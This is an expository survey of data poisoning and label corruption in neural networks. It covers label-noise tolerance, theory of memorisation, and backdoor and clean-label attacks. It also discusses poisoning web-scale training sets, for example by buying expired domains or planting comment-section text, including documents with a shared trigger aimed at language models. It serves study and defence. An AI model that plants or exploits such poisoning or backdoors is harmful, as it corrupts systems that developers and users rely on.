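# Data poisoning and label corruption in neural network training

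## Kinds of corrupted data and how damage is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Label corruption, in which training examples have the wrong labels, can also be deliberate, but it can result from annotators' mistakes too. In both cases, the practical questions are how much of the training data has to be bad before the trained model goes wrong, and how it goes wrong.

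### How training works

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep-learning system by its network, its dataset, an objective that scores the network on that dataset, and a rule for updating the weights. In supervised learning each of the n training examples is a pair: an input xᵢ, such as a photograph, and a label yᵢ, such as "cat". The objective, usually called the loss, is large when the network's output disagrees with the labels. Averaged over the dataset it reads

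L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the weights, f for the network and ℓ for the penalty on one example. Training starts from random weights and repeats a small correction, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old). The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. This is gradient descent. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them.

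Language models need no annotators because the input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next. A false document therefore corrupts both the inputs and the labels. The update rule doesn't check whether yᵢ is true, so a wrong label affects the weights in the same way as a right one.

### Where bad examples come from

Many wrong labels come from ordinary labelling. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, then showed flagged items to five paid workers each. They estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged items. They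 mostly concern test data, but training labels usually come from the same crowdsourced or automatic process.

Newer audits have found higher error rates. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of the standard benchmark for document classification and found an error rate of about 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% among résumés to 31.3% among letters. These rates depend partly on how one distinguishes a letter from a memo, since the original release did not define its categories and Larson and Leach had to supply definitions.

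The other large source is the open web. Datasets now contain billions of items, too many to read. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who takes over an address controls what later users download from it. They calculated that buying $60 worth of expired domain names would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

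Some opponents of AI now run tools that feed web crawlers junk pages or code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a released training set for language models. This is a tiny share of an archive of billions of pages, and it doesn't show that any model was affected. More worryingly, a public filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of the code samples from one poisoning service, although 66.5% of the samples had fabricated facts, misused interfaces or broken logic. The same pipeline passed 95.0% of ordinary source code. The poisoned samples passed at a similar rate because the filters test whether a file looks like code.

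In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of Common Crawl documents that an attacker could reach by posting in public comment sections. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a modern training set. The true figure is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that the attacker could post on every page with a detected comment section.

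### Noise, poisoning and the attacker's aims

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by chance, while poisoning means corruption that an adversary chooses. A single flipped label looks the same in both cases. Random mistakes pull the weights in many directions and partly cancel, but an attacker can select corrupted examples that all pull the same way. According to Carlini and colleagues' summary of the experiments, large networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, but tiny amounts of adversarial data can plant specific errors.

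Real labelling mistakes fall between uniformly random errors and deliberate attacks. Northcutt and colleagues note that a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", and they found that most of the errors were systematic in this way. Nobody plans these mistakes, but they favour particular wrong labels, so results for uniformly random errors may underestimate the damage from real ones.

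Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An availability attack, also called an untargeted attack, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack aims to cause wrong answers on one or a few chosen test inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack trains the model to give a response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor attack to BadNets in 2017.

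What the attacker may alter is a separate matter, and *SAGE* (2026) rightly keeps it apart from the aim. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both. Input-only attacks go by the name "clean-label", because a person checking the data would find each label correct. The usual pairings are these:

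| Aim | What the attacker usually changes | Needed at test time | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Labels only; sometimes inputs only | Nothing | Large, if the attack works |
| Wrong answer on one chosen input | Inputs only | Nothing | Little or none |
| Backdoor | Both; sometimes only one of them | The trigger, placed in the input | Little or none |

Flipping labels is the simplest way to lower overall accuracy, though NIST warns that it may require corrupting a large share of the data. For a targeted attack, control over labels makes the task almost trivial, since the attacker can insert a few copies of the target with the wrong label. Researchers therefore mostly study the harder clean-label version, in which the attacker cannot change labels. In one such attack, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images until the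 network's internal response to them resembles its response to the target. The trained network then gives the target their label. The restriction on labels is realistic in some fields, such as malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a database but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels.

### Counting the corruption and scoring the damage

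The amount of corrupted data in a training set can be stated as the poison count, k, which is the number of corrupted examples, or as the corrupted fraction, ε = k/n, where n is the total number of examples. The same poison count is a smaller fraction of a larger training set. For example, 250 poisoned documents make up 25% of a set of one thousand documents, but only 0.00025% of a set of one hundred million.

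Whether the fraction or the number of poisoned examples matters more is an empirical question, and the choice of unit can mislead. The 0.01% of LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 is a small fraction but about 40,000 images, while for language models a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough. Papers also divide by different totals. Corrupting 5% of one class in a dataset with ten equal classes corrupts only 0.5% of the whole dataset, so ε is 0.5%. Adding 250 poisoned documents to 1,000 clean ones gives an ε of 20%, not 25%, because the total is now 1,250.

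Measuring damage requires two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on test inputs that have correct labels and no trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Experimenters normally leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since classifying those correctly would count as a successful attack even for an unpoisoned model.

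A small experiment shows why one score is not enough to measure the damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network, on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the data, either by giving images random wrong labels or by adding a small white square to them and relabelling them as one fixed class.

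With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. With the white square on 5% of the images, logistic regression kept its 90.1% clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded on 98.6% of triggered inputs. Against the random forest, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST. Across all the backdoor runs, the attack success rate stayed between 96.7% and 100%. The experiment used one random seed and 2,000 test images per dataset, so differences of half a point mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of damage is far larger. Someone checking only clean accuracy would have noticed the flipped labels in the linear models but missed the backdoor in nearly every case.

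### What a network does with an example

Two networks can fit the same bad data in different ways, which affects how they behave on new inputs. A feature is a direction or pattern in the input that the network's internal units respond to, such as an edge, a word, or possibly a trigger. The simplest model with features has the form z(x) = Σ Wⱼφⱼ(x), where the φⱼ are the features and the Wⱼ are their weights. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses this formula to contrast older "kernel" models, which hold the φⱼ fixed and fit only the Wⱼ, with deep networks, which can also adapt the φⱼ to the data. This adaptation is called feature learning. Researchers disagree about its exact definition, but according to Simon and colleagues, all agree that the network's internal responses to a given example must at least change from their starting values.

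Lazy training is the regime where this hardly happens. The name comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who showed that it depends on scale. Start from a network whose output is near zero and multiply that output by a large constant. Tiny changes in the weights now produce large changes in the output, so training can fit the labels before the weights have gone anywhere. Over so short a distance the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀,

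f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

and the gradient at θ₀ acts as a fixed set of features. Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration with a network of 200 hidden units learning to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the 200 units grow and turn towards the three directions that matter. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still falls but the units stay almost where they began.

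Theorists often study the lazy regime because the mathematics of linear models is well understood. But it probably doesn't describe practical networks well, since Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks performed worse when forced into it. A proof about poisoning in a lazy network may therefore not hold for a network that can learn a new feature for the trigger.

Memorisation is another route. A network memorises an example when it fits it through details peculiar to that example and not through a pattern shared with others. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) turns this into a test: train with the example and without it, and compare. As a number,

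mem(i) = P(model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ at xᵢ) − P(model trained without example i predicts yᵢ at xᵢ)

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat carries the label "truck". Without it in the training set, a good model says "cat"; if the model says "truck" once the photograph is included, the score is close to 1.

A highly memorised example is not necessarily bad. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image, as one would expect if some correct examples are rare. Poisoned examples can also have low memorisation. If 250 poisoned documents share a trigger, removing one probably changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the same response from the other 249.

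### The mean, the median and two quantities

One of the simplest learners takes n numbers and returns their average. If an attacker moves a fraction ε of the numbers by a distance R in the same direction, the sum changes by εnR, so the mean moves by exactly εR. When R is bounded, the worst-case harm is therefore proportional to the corrupted fraction. For example, an attacker who can move 1% of the numbers by at most 5 can shift the mean by at most 0.05.

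If there is no bound on how much each value can change, limiting the fraction of corrupted data does not protect the mean. An attacker can shift the mean of n numbers by D by changing just one of them by nD. For example, the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean of 10, but adding a million to the last raises the mean to 200,010. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) uses this single-point attack to show that the mean is not robust to contamination.

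The median of those five numbers is still 10. If the attacker had added the million to the 8 instead, the median would have become 11, the next value in the original order. In general, if the attacker changes k of the n values, where n is odd and k is below n/2, the new median lies within k places of the old one in the sorted clean data. Originally, (n + 1)/2 + k values were no larger than the clean value k places above the old median. The attacker can have removed at most k of them, so at least (n + 1)/2 remain. These are a majority, so the new median cannot lie above that clean value. The same argument shows that it cannot lie more than k places below the old median.

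In a large sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, corrupting 1% of the values shifts the median by at most about 0.025, and corrupting 10% shifts it by at most about 0.25, no matter how extreme the corrupted values are. The shift is no longer limited once half the values are corrupted, because nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

The answer also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) distinguishes Huber's model, in which the adversary can only add outliers without seeing the clean sample, from a stronger model, in which the adversary inspects the sample and then alters up to a fraction ε of it. The bound on the median holds even against the stronger adversary. Ordinary sampling error adds to the shift caused by corruption. More data reduces the sampling error, but it reduces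 the shift only if ε also falls, as it does when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows.

Gradient descent behaves much more like a mean than a median, since the gradient at each step is an average over examples. If corruption changes the gradients of a fraction ε of the examples by the same vector v, the full gradient changes by εv. The comparison is rough, because the effects of thousands of steps accumulate and each step depends on the last, but it gives two quantities to track, the amount of corruption (as a fraction or a count) and its position relative to the clean data.

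The effect of moving an example depends on the direction as well as the distance. Suppose each example consists of two measurements, and the second is always zero in the clean data. Moving 1% of the examples by 5 along the first measurement shifts its average by 0.05, which is negligible compared with the spread of the clean values. Moving them by 5 along the second shifts its average by the same amount, but no clean example varies there, so a classifier can learn how that measurement relates to the label only from the corrupted examples.

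## Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

Large image networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, while keeping the networks and training settings the same. Inception, a convolutional network, still reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, it scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

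Fitting random labels took only slightly longer than fitting true ones. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, stopped an older network, AlexNet, from fitting random labels, but it did not stop Inception. Low training error is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the randomised share increased. At intermediate levels, the networks learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

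### More wrong labels than right ones

In that experiment, each random label replaced the true one, so adding noise also removed correct examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated the two effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correct example, added r randomly labelled examples for each one, and tested on clean data.

On MNIST with r = 100, a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10 with r = 10, a 101-layer network reached 85%. On ImageNet with r = 5, the true class was among the network's top five predictions for 70% of test images. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the corrupted fractions ε were about 89% for MNIST, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 83% for ImageNet.

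The correct label is still the most common one, which explains most of this. With r = 100, pictures of a 7 get 100 random labels for every label deliberately set to "7". About ten of those random labels are also "7", so out of every 101 labels, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits. Nearly nine labels in ten are wrong.

A lead of one label in 101 is too small to detect in a single image, so the network has to pool labels over many similar images. For an image of a 7, the gap between the counts of "7" and "1" labels averages 1, but it varies by about 4.5 from one random draw to the next. Over m correct examples that the network treats alike, the average gap grows to m, while the variation grows only to about 4.5√m. When m is 2,000, the average gap is 2,000 and the variation is about 200.

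The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much clean data is needed at a given noise level. With K classes, the variation is about √(2rm/K), so m must grow in proportion to r to keep the gap at a fixed multiple of the variation. Rolnick and colleagues measured close to this on MNIST, where reaching 90% took about 2,000 correct labels at r = 10 and 10,000 at r = 50. Over all their runs, the number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than r.

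In training, the pooling happens within each batch, where the gradients from random labels roughly cancel and the gradient from the small surplus of correct labels remains. As expected, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of label noise. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

Rolnick and colleagues found essentially identical results when they drew the noisy examples from other images. They ran this check on a smaller version of MNIST with 2,500 correct labels. In the original design, most of the noisy examples were extra copies of the same images, which could have made the networks look more robust than they are, because a network gives each image only one output and so cannot memorise conflicting labels for it.

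### Errors that favour one wrong class

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The true label then has a share of 1 − ε and each wrong label has ε/(K − 1). The true label is the most common as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), which is the same as ε < (K − 1)/K

For ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved that below this limit, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows, without any special treatment of the noise.

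If all the errors on a class go to one wrong class, the condition becomes 1 − ε > ε, and the limit falls to one half. When 60% of the labels are wrong, the true label keeps 40%. If the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each gets only 6.7%, but if they all go to one class, that class gets 60%, and a network that follows the majority learns the wrong class.

Rolnick and colleagues tested the transition directly by skewing the random labels in MNIST, with r = 20, more and more towards one wrong class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong label was almost as common as the true one. They stressed that they had studied only non-adversarial noise. An attacker can overturn the majority of correct labels for a single digit by relabelling just over half of the 7s as 1s, which corrupts only about 5% of the examples in a balanced ten-class dataset.

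With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the limit is one half in any case. Write the classes as y = +1 and y = −1 and flip each label with probability η, which here is the flip rate and not the learning rate. The average of the noisy label ỹ at an input x is

E[ỹ | x] = (1 − η)·y + η·(−y) = (1 − 2η)·y

Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η. Half the signal remains at a flip rate of 25%, a fifth at 40%, and none at 50%. Above 50%, the sign reverses. With squared-error loss, the labels enter the gradient only through the average of ỹᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so that part of the gradient scales by the same factor.

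Flipping labels shrinks the signal but not the sampling error, so the number of examples needed to detect the signal grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. This factor is 4 at a flip rate of 25%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise* that when every input has one definite true class, unlimited noisy data can lead to perfect accuracy if and only if the true label is the most common one at each input. The overall error rate may not show whether this condition is met. If a wrong label is the most common one for a share s of the inputs, then with K classes, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an error below s(K − 1)/K. When the classes overlap, only evenly spread errors are sure to be harmless.

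All these limits assume plenty of data and a learner that follows the majority. A network that memorises individual labels may do much worse. Zhang and colleagues' networks did, with test error rising steadily instead of staying low until 90%.

### Modular addition with wrong answers

A network can also memorise wrong labels and still predict well on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. It is hard to see which parts of a network trained on photographs do the memorising, so Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used a task with a known solution, addition modulo 97. This works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 13. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones.

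The known solution uses waves. Hidden unit j has a frequency ωⱼ and two phases, aⱼ and bⱼ. Its weights for the two input numbers m and n are

cos(2πωⱼm/97 + aⱼ) and cos(2πωⱼn/97 + bⱼ)

The unit adds these two values and squares the sum. Squaring produces the product of the two cosines, and by a standard identity that product contains cos(2πωⱼ(m + n)/97 + aⱼ + bⱼ). The unit has now computed a wave that depends on the sum m + n. Its output weight for each candidate answer q is another wave, cos(2πωⱼq/97 + aⱼ + bⱼ), and multiplying the two gives a term proportional to

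cos(2πωⱼ(m + n − q)/97)

This term is largest when q equals the right answer, m + n modulo 97, whatever the frequency. The multiplication also produces unwanted terms, but they contain phases that differ at random between units, so they cancel when the network sums many units, leaving the terms that peak at the right answer.

A unit that follows this rule has periodic weights, and one can measure that. Doshi and colleagues split each unit's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio,

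IPR = Σ|w̃ᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|w̃ᵢ|²)²

where w̃ᵢ is the strength of frequency i. The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 when all are equally strong.

Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs and reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers. Its units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. Doshi and colleagues then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but still solved unseen pairs, and its training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training examples with correct labels. When they started with the most periodic, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the memorised wrong answers. This is good evidence that the network used different units to memorise wrong answers and to solve unseen pairs.

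Regularisation changed how much the network memorised:

| Weight decay | Wrong training answers memorised | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Near 100% |
| 5 | Some | Near 100% |
| 15 | Almost none | Near 100% |
| 20 | None | Near chance, after reaching 100% earlier in training |

At a weight decay of 15, nearly all the network's units had become periodic, and it gave the true answer even for pairs whose training answer was wrong. A weight decay of 20 eventually shrank the weights to almost zero. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also favoured periodic units, probably because several units can share a frequency and substitute for one another. Batch normalisation, which rescales the units' outputs, left the memorising units in place but scaled down their outputs.

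When the corrupted fraction was very high or there were few training pairs, the network memorised all the training pairs and did no better than guessing on unseen ones. With more training pairs, it could tolerate a larger corrupted fraction, as in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments.

Other setups are much less tolerant. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) trained on only 30% of the pairs and used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.98% when none of the training answers were wrong, 55% when 10% were wrong and 0.4% when 30% were wrong. The counting limit for 97 classes is about 99%, so it does not predict what a network will achieve with fewer than 3,000 examples.

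Even the failed networks had learned much of the rule, though. Swaroop read off the main frequency and phases of each unit, replaced the weights with perfect waves, and raised accuracy from 0.4% to 95.8%. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied networks trained with 80% of the answers wrong. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, accuracy on unseen pairs became nearly perfect. Removing whole units helped much less, so the rule and the memorised answers were mixed within the same units in these ReLU networks. The clean separation that Doshi and colleagues found may be partly due to their squaring units. Both methods of recovering the rule depended on knowing in advance that the solution is periodic, and nobody has a comparable formula for recognising photographs.

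It is also unclear which labels a network fits first. Under certain conditions, a two-layer network provably fits the clean examples first, which would make early stopping useful. Liu and Lu observed the opposite order, by a small margin, in both modular addition and MNIST. They computed each step from the whole dataset instead of small batches, and suggest that wrong labels then produce larger gradients per example at the start.

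### Corrupted images with correct labels

The inputs can be corrupted instead of the labels. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) kept all the labels correct but gave each pixel of every training image a probability p of being replaced with random noise. Every example was corrupted, so ε was 100%, and p measured how heavily each one was corrupted. They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and tested them on clean images.

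At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognise the training images, but the networks still scored about 80–90% on MNIST and 70–80% on the other two datasets. At p = 0.8, accuracy was about 70% or higher on all three datasets. It fell to 10%, the level expected from random guessing, only as p approached 1.

Averaging explains this result too. A pixel keeps its value x with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a noise value with mean u, so its expected value is (1 − p)x + pu. The average of many noisy images of a class is therefore the average clean image scaled by 1 − p, plus a constant. The factor 1 − p plays the same role as 1 − 2η did for flipped labels.

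Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed mathematically that very wide networks in the lazy regime end up using these averages when the noise is heavy. To leading order, such a network compares a test image x with the average clean image x̄ⁱ of each class i and picks the class with the highest score

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ)

where d is the number of pixels and x̄ is the average over all classes. The depth of the network and the type of unit do not affect the rule. This is a very simple classifier, with one template per class. The strength of the signal relative to the noise grows as

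(1 − p)² · d · N/C

for N training images in C classes. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.97 therefore takes about 11 times as many images to keep the same ratio. In trained networks at p = 0.97, the measured ratio grew with Nd almost exactly as predicted. The simple rule matched the networks' outputs closely for p above about 0.9, and below that they started to depart from it.

How well the rule works depends on the dataset. Comparing templates works fairly well on MNIST because the average 0 looks different from the average 1. But suppose images in one class have either the left or right half lit, while those in the other class are either fully lit or fully dark. Both averages are the same uniform grey, so comparing templates cannot separate the classes.

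### Human labelling errors

Human labelling errors depend on the input and favour some wrong labels over others. Researchers often imitate them with pair noise, in which each class has one favoured wrong label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) says pair noise is harder than uniform noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible. Plausibility may not be the main reason, since concentrating each class's errors on one wrong label lowers the limit from (K − 1)/K to one half. In Rolnick and colleagues' tests on MNIST, noise that favoured easily confused digits was slightly less harmful than noise that favoured arbitrary ones.

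Pair noise treats all images of a class alike, whereas people make more mistakes on blurry or ambiguous ones. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, imitated this by blurring, distorting or otherwise degrading images and having a group of classifiers label them. On CIFAR-10, some settings produced labels closer to human disagreement than an existing synthetic benchmark did. Two popular training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in some of these settings although they had coped with similar error rates from unreliable labellers, so the error rate alone evidently doesn't determine the damage. Experts' mistakes may be even harder to imitate. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that a standard way of generating input-dependent errors picks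 its directions at random, so the errors may not resemble those of specialists.

CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from paid online workers. In one set of its labels, 17.23% are wrong. *LARP* (2025), which studies how to filter a dataset before others train on it, got similar results with these labels and with uniform errors.

Zhu and colleagues used a noisier dataset, in which 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They compared the predictions of two simple classifiers, one trained on clean labels and the other on noisy ones, and estimated that the most common label for an image was wrong for at most 4% of images. This is a conjecture because it relies on the classifiers' own probabilities, but it would explain why so many errors do limited damage. A linear classifier trained on the noisy labels reached 95.71% accuracy. It took its features from DINOv2, a network already trained on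 images without labels, so the wrong labels could not distort those features. When they trained a whole network on noisy labels instead, it overfitted and its accuracy fell as the noise increased.

Networks also tolerate ordinary human labeling errors, unless the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of input. In the benchmark of scanned documents that Larson and Leach audited, 31.3% of the letters had wrong labels, which is well below half. But if most of those errors fell on short letters that look like memos, more than half of the short letters could be labeled "memo", and a network trained on them would learn to classify them as memos.

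## A two-layer network trained on flipped labels

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that a small convolutional network first learns the pattern that the correctly labelled examples share. At that point, it still assigns the mislabelled examples to their true classes. If training continues, it memorises the wrong labels as well. The model is simple enough that one can follow the gradient step by step and see when the memorised labels harm predictions on new inputs.

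### Signal patches and noise patches

The data has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch is yμ, where μ is a fixed vector called the signal, so the patch is μ in the first class and −μ in the second. The other patch, ξ, is noise, made up of d independent random values with standard deviation σ, drawn anew for each example and unrelated to its class. An input is roughly like a photograph in which one region shows the object and the rest is background.

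Some training labels are then flipped at random. A fraction τ₊ of the first class gets the label −1 and a fraction τ₋ of the second gets +1, with both fractions below one half. Since the classes are balanced, the corrupted fraction of the whole training set is ε = (τ₊ + τ₋)/2.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the lengths of the two patches:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal and σ√d is the typical length of a noise patch. Most of the results depend on n·SNR², where n is the number of training examples. For example, if n = 100 and n·SNR² = 5, the signal patch is about 22% as long as the noise patch.

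The network has m filters for class +1 and m for class −1. Each filter has a weight vector w. It takes the dot product of w with each of the input's two patches, replaces negative results with zero, and adds the two results. The network's output f is the average over the first group of filters minus the average over the second, and the sign of f gives the predicted class. Training changes only the filters' weights, by gradient descent on the loss log(1 + exp(−ỹf)), where ỹ is the observed label.

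Every gradient in this model is a combination of μ and the n noise patches in the training set. At any point in training, each filter is therefore exactly

w = w₀ + jγ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where w₀ is its random starting value and j is the class it votes for. The signal coefficient γ is roughly how strongly the filter responds to the signal of its class. The noise coefficient ρᵢ is roughly how strongly it responds to the noise patch of training example i. No other example contains that patch, so ρᵢ measures memorisation. This decomposition comes from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*.

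The coefficients hardly interfere with each other when d is large. The dot product of two different noise patches is of order σ²√d, while the dot product of a patch with itself is about σ²d. With d = 10,000, the first is about 1% of the second, so a filter can respond to one noise patch almost without changing its response to the others.

Averaging the coefficients over filters gives a simple formula for how well the network fits a training example:

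correct label: ỹf ≈ ρᵢ + γ

flipped label: ỹf ≈ ρᵢ − γ

A positive margin means the prediction agrees with the observed label. For a flipped example, the signal pushes the output towards the true class and the memorised noise patch pushes it towards the wrong label.

### Why correct labels come first

How much an example contributes to the gradient depends on how badly the network fits it. Its weight is

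gᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(ỹᵢf(xᵢ)))

This is about 1/2 at the start, falls towards 0 once the network fits the label, and rises towards 1 if the prediction is confidently different from the label. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent adds these amounts to the coefficients:

change in γ = (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·(Σ gᵢ over correct labels − Σ gᵢ over flipped labels)

change in ρᵢ = (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢ

The sums run over the examples whose signal activates the filter, and these examples make up one of the two classes. Among the filters that push the output toward the observed label, the second formula applies to those that respond to ξᵢ, which is about half of them at the start of training.

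All the examples in a class contribute to γ, but only example i contributes to ρᵢ. Suppose both flip rates equal τ. While all the weights are still near 1/2, the n/2 examples in a class add up to (1 − 2τ)·n/2 contributions in the right direction. Averaging over filters then gives

γ/ρᵢ ≈ (1 − 2τ)·n·SNR²

Random flips shrank the average label by the same factor, 1 − 2τ, in the earlier two-class case. If the ratio is above 1, the signal outweighs the noise, so correct examples have positive margins and flipped ones have negative margins. This is the first stage in Han and colleagues' theorem. At the end of this stage, every signal coefficient exceeds every noise coefficient, and the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

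The signal's lead then shifts weight in the updates toward the flipped examples. Suppose γ has reached 2 and the noise coefficients average 0.5. A correct example has a margin of 2.5 and a weight of about 0.08. A flipped example has a margin of −1.5 and a weight of about 0.82, so its noise coefficient grows nearly 11 times as fast as a correct example's. With 10% of labels flipped, the flipped examples outweigh the correct ones in the update for γ (0.1 × 0.82 against 0.9 × 0.08), and the signal coefficient starts to fall. Han and colleagues proved that it can rise and fall during this second stage but never drops below zero.

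The noise coefficients of flipped examples must eventually overtake the signal, because the training loss would otherwise stay high. An example with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. If a fixed share of the training set kept such margins, the average loss could not fall below 0.69 times that share. The theorem also shows that gradient descent brings the average loss below any positive target. Once the average over n training examples is below 0.69/n, every example has a loss below log 2 and therefore a positive margin, so the network fits every wrong label.

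### The conditions behind the proof

The main condition is that n·SNR² is of constant order, meaning that it stays between two fixed positive numbers as n and d grow. The flip rates must also stay constant. The dimension d must exceed a large multiple of n², up to logarithmic factors, so that the noise patches barely overlap. The signal must be long compared with σ, the learning rate must be small, and there must be enough filters for about half of them to respond to each noise patch at the start. The initial weights must be small enough that what the filters learn soon outweighs them, which makes this feature learning rather than lazy training.

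The written-out proof requires much stricter conditions than the rough calculation above. Its worked example takes n·SNR² between about 5.2 and 5.5 and requires flip rates below about 0.6%. Different constants would widen the range for n·SNR², but the proof as written covers only very rare flips.

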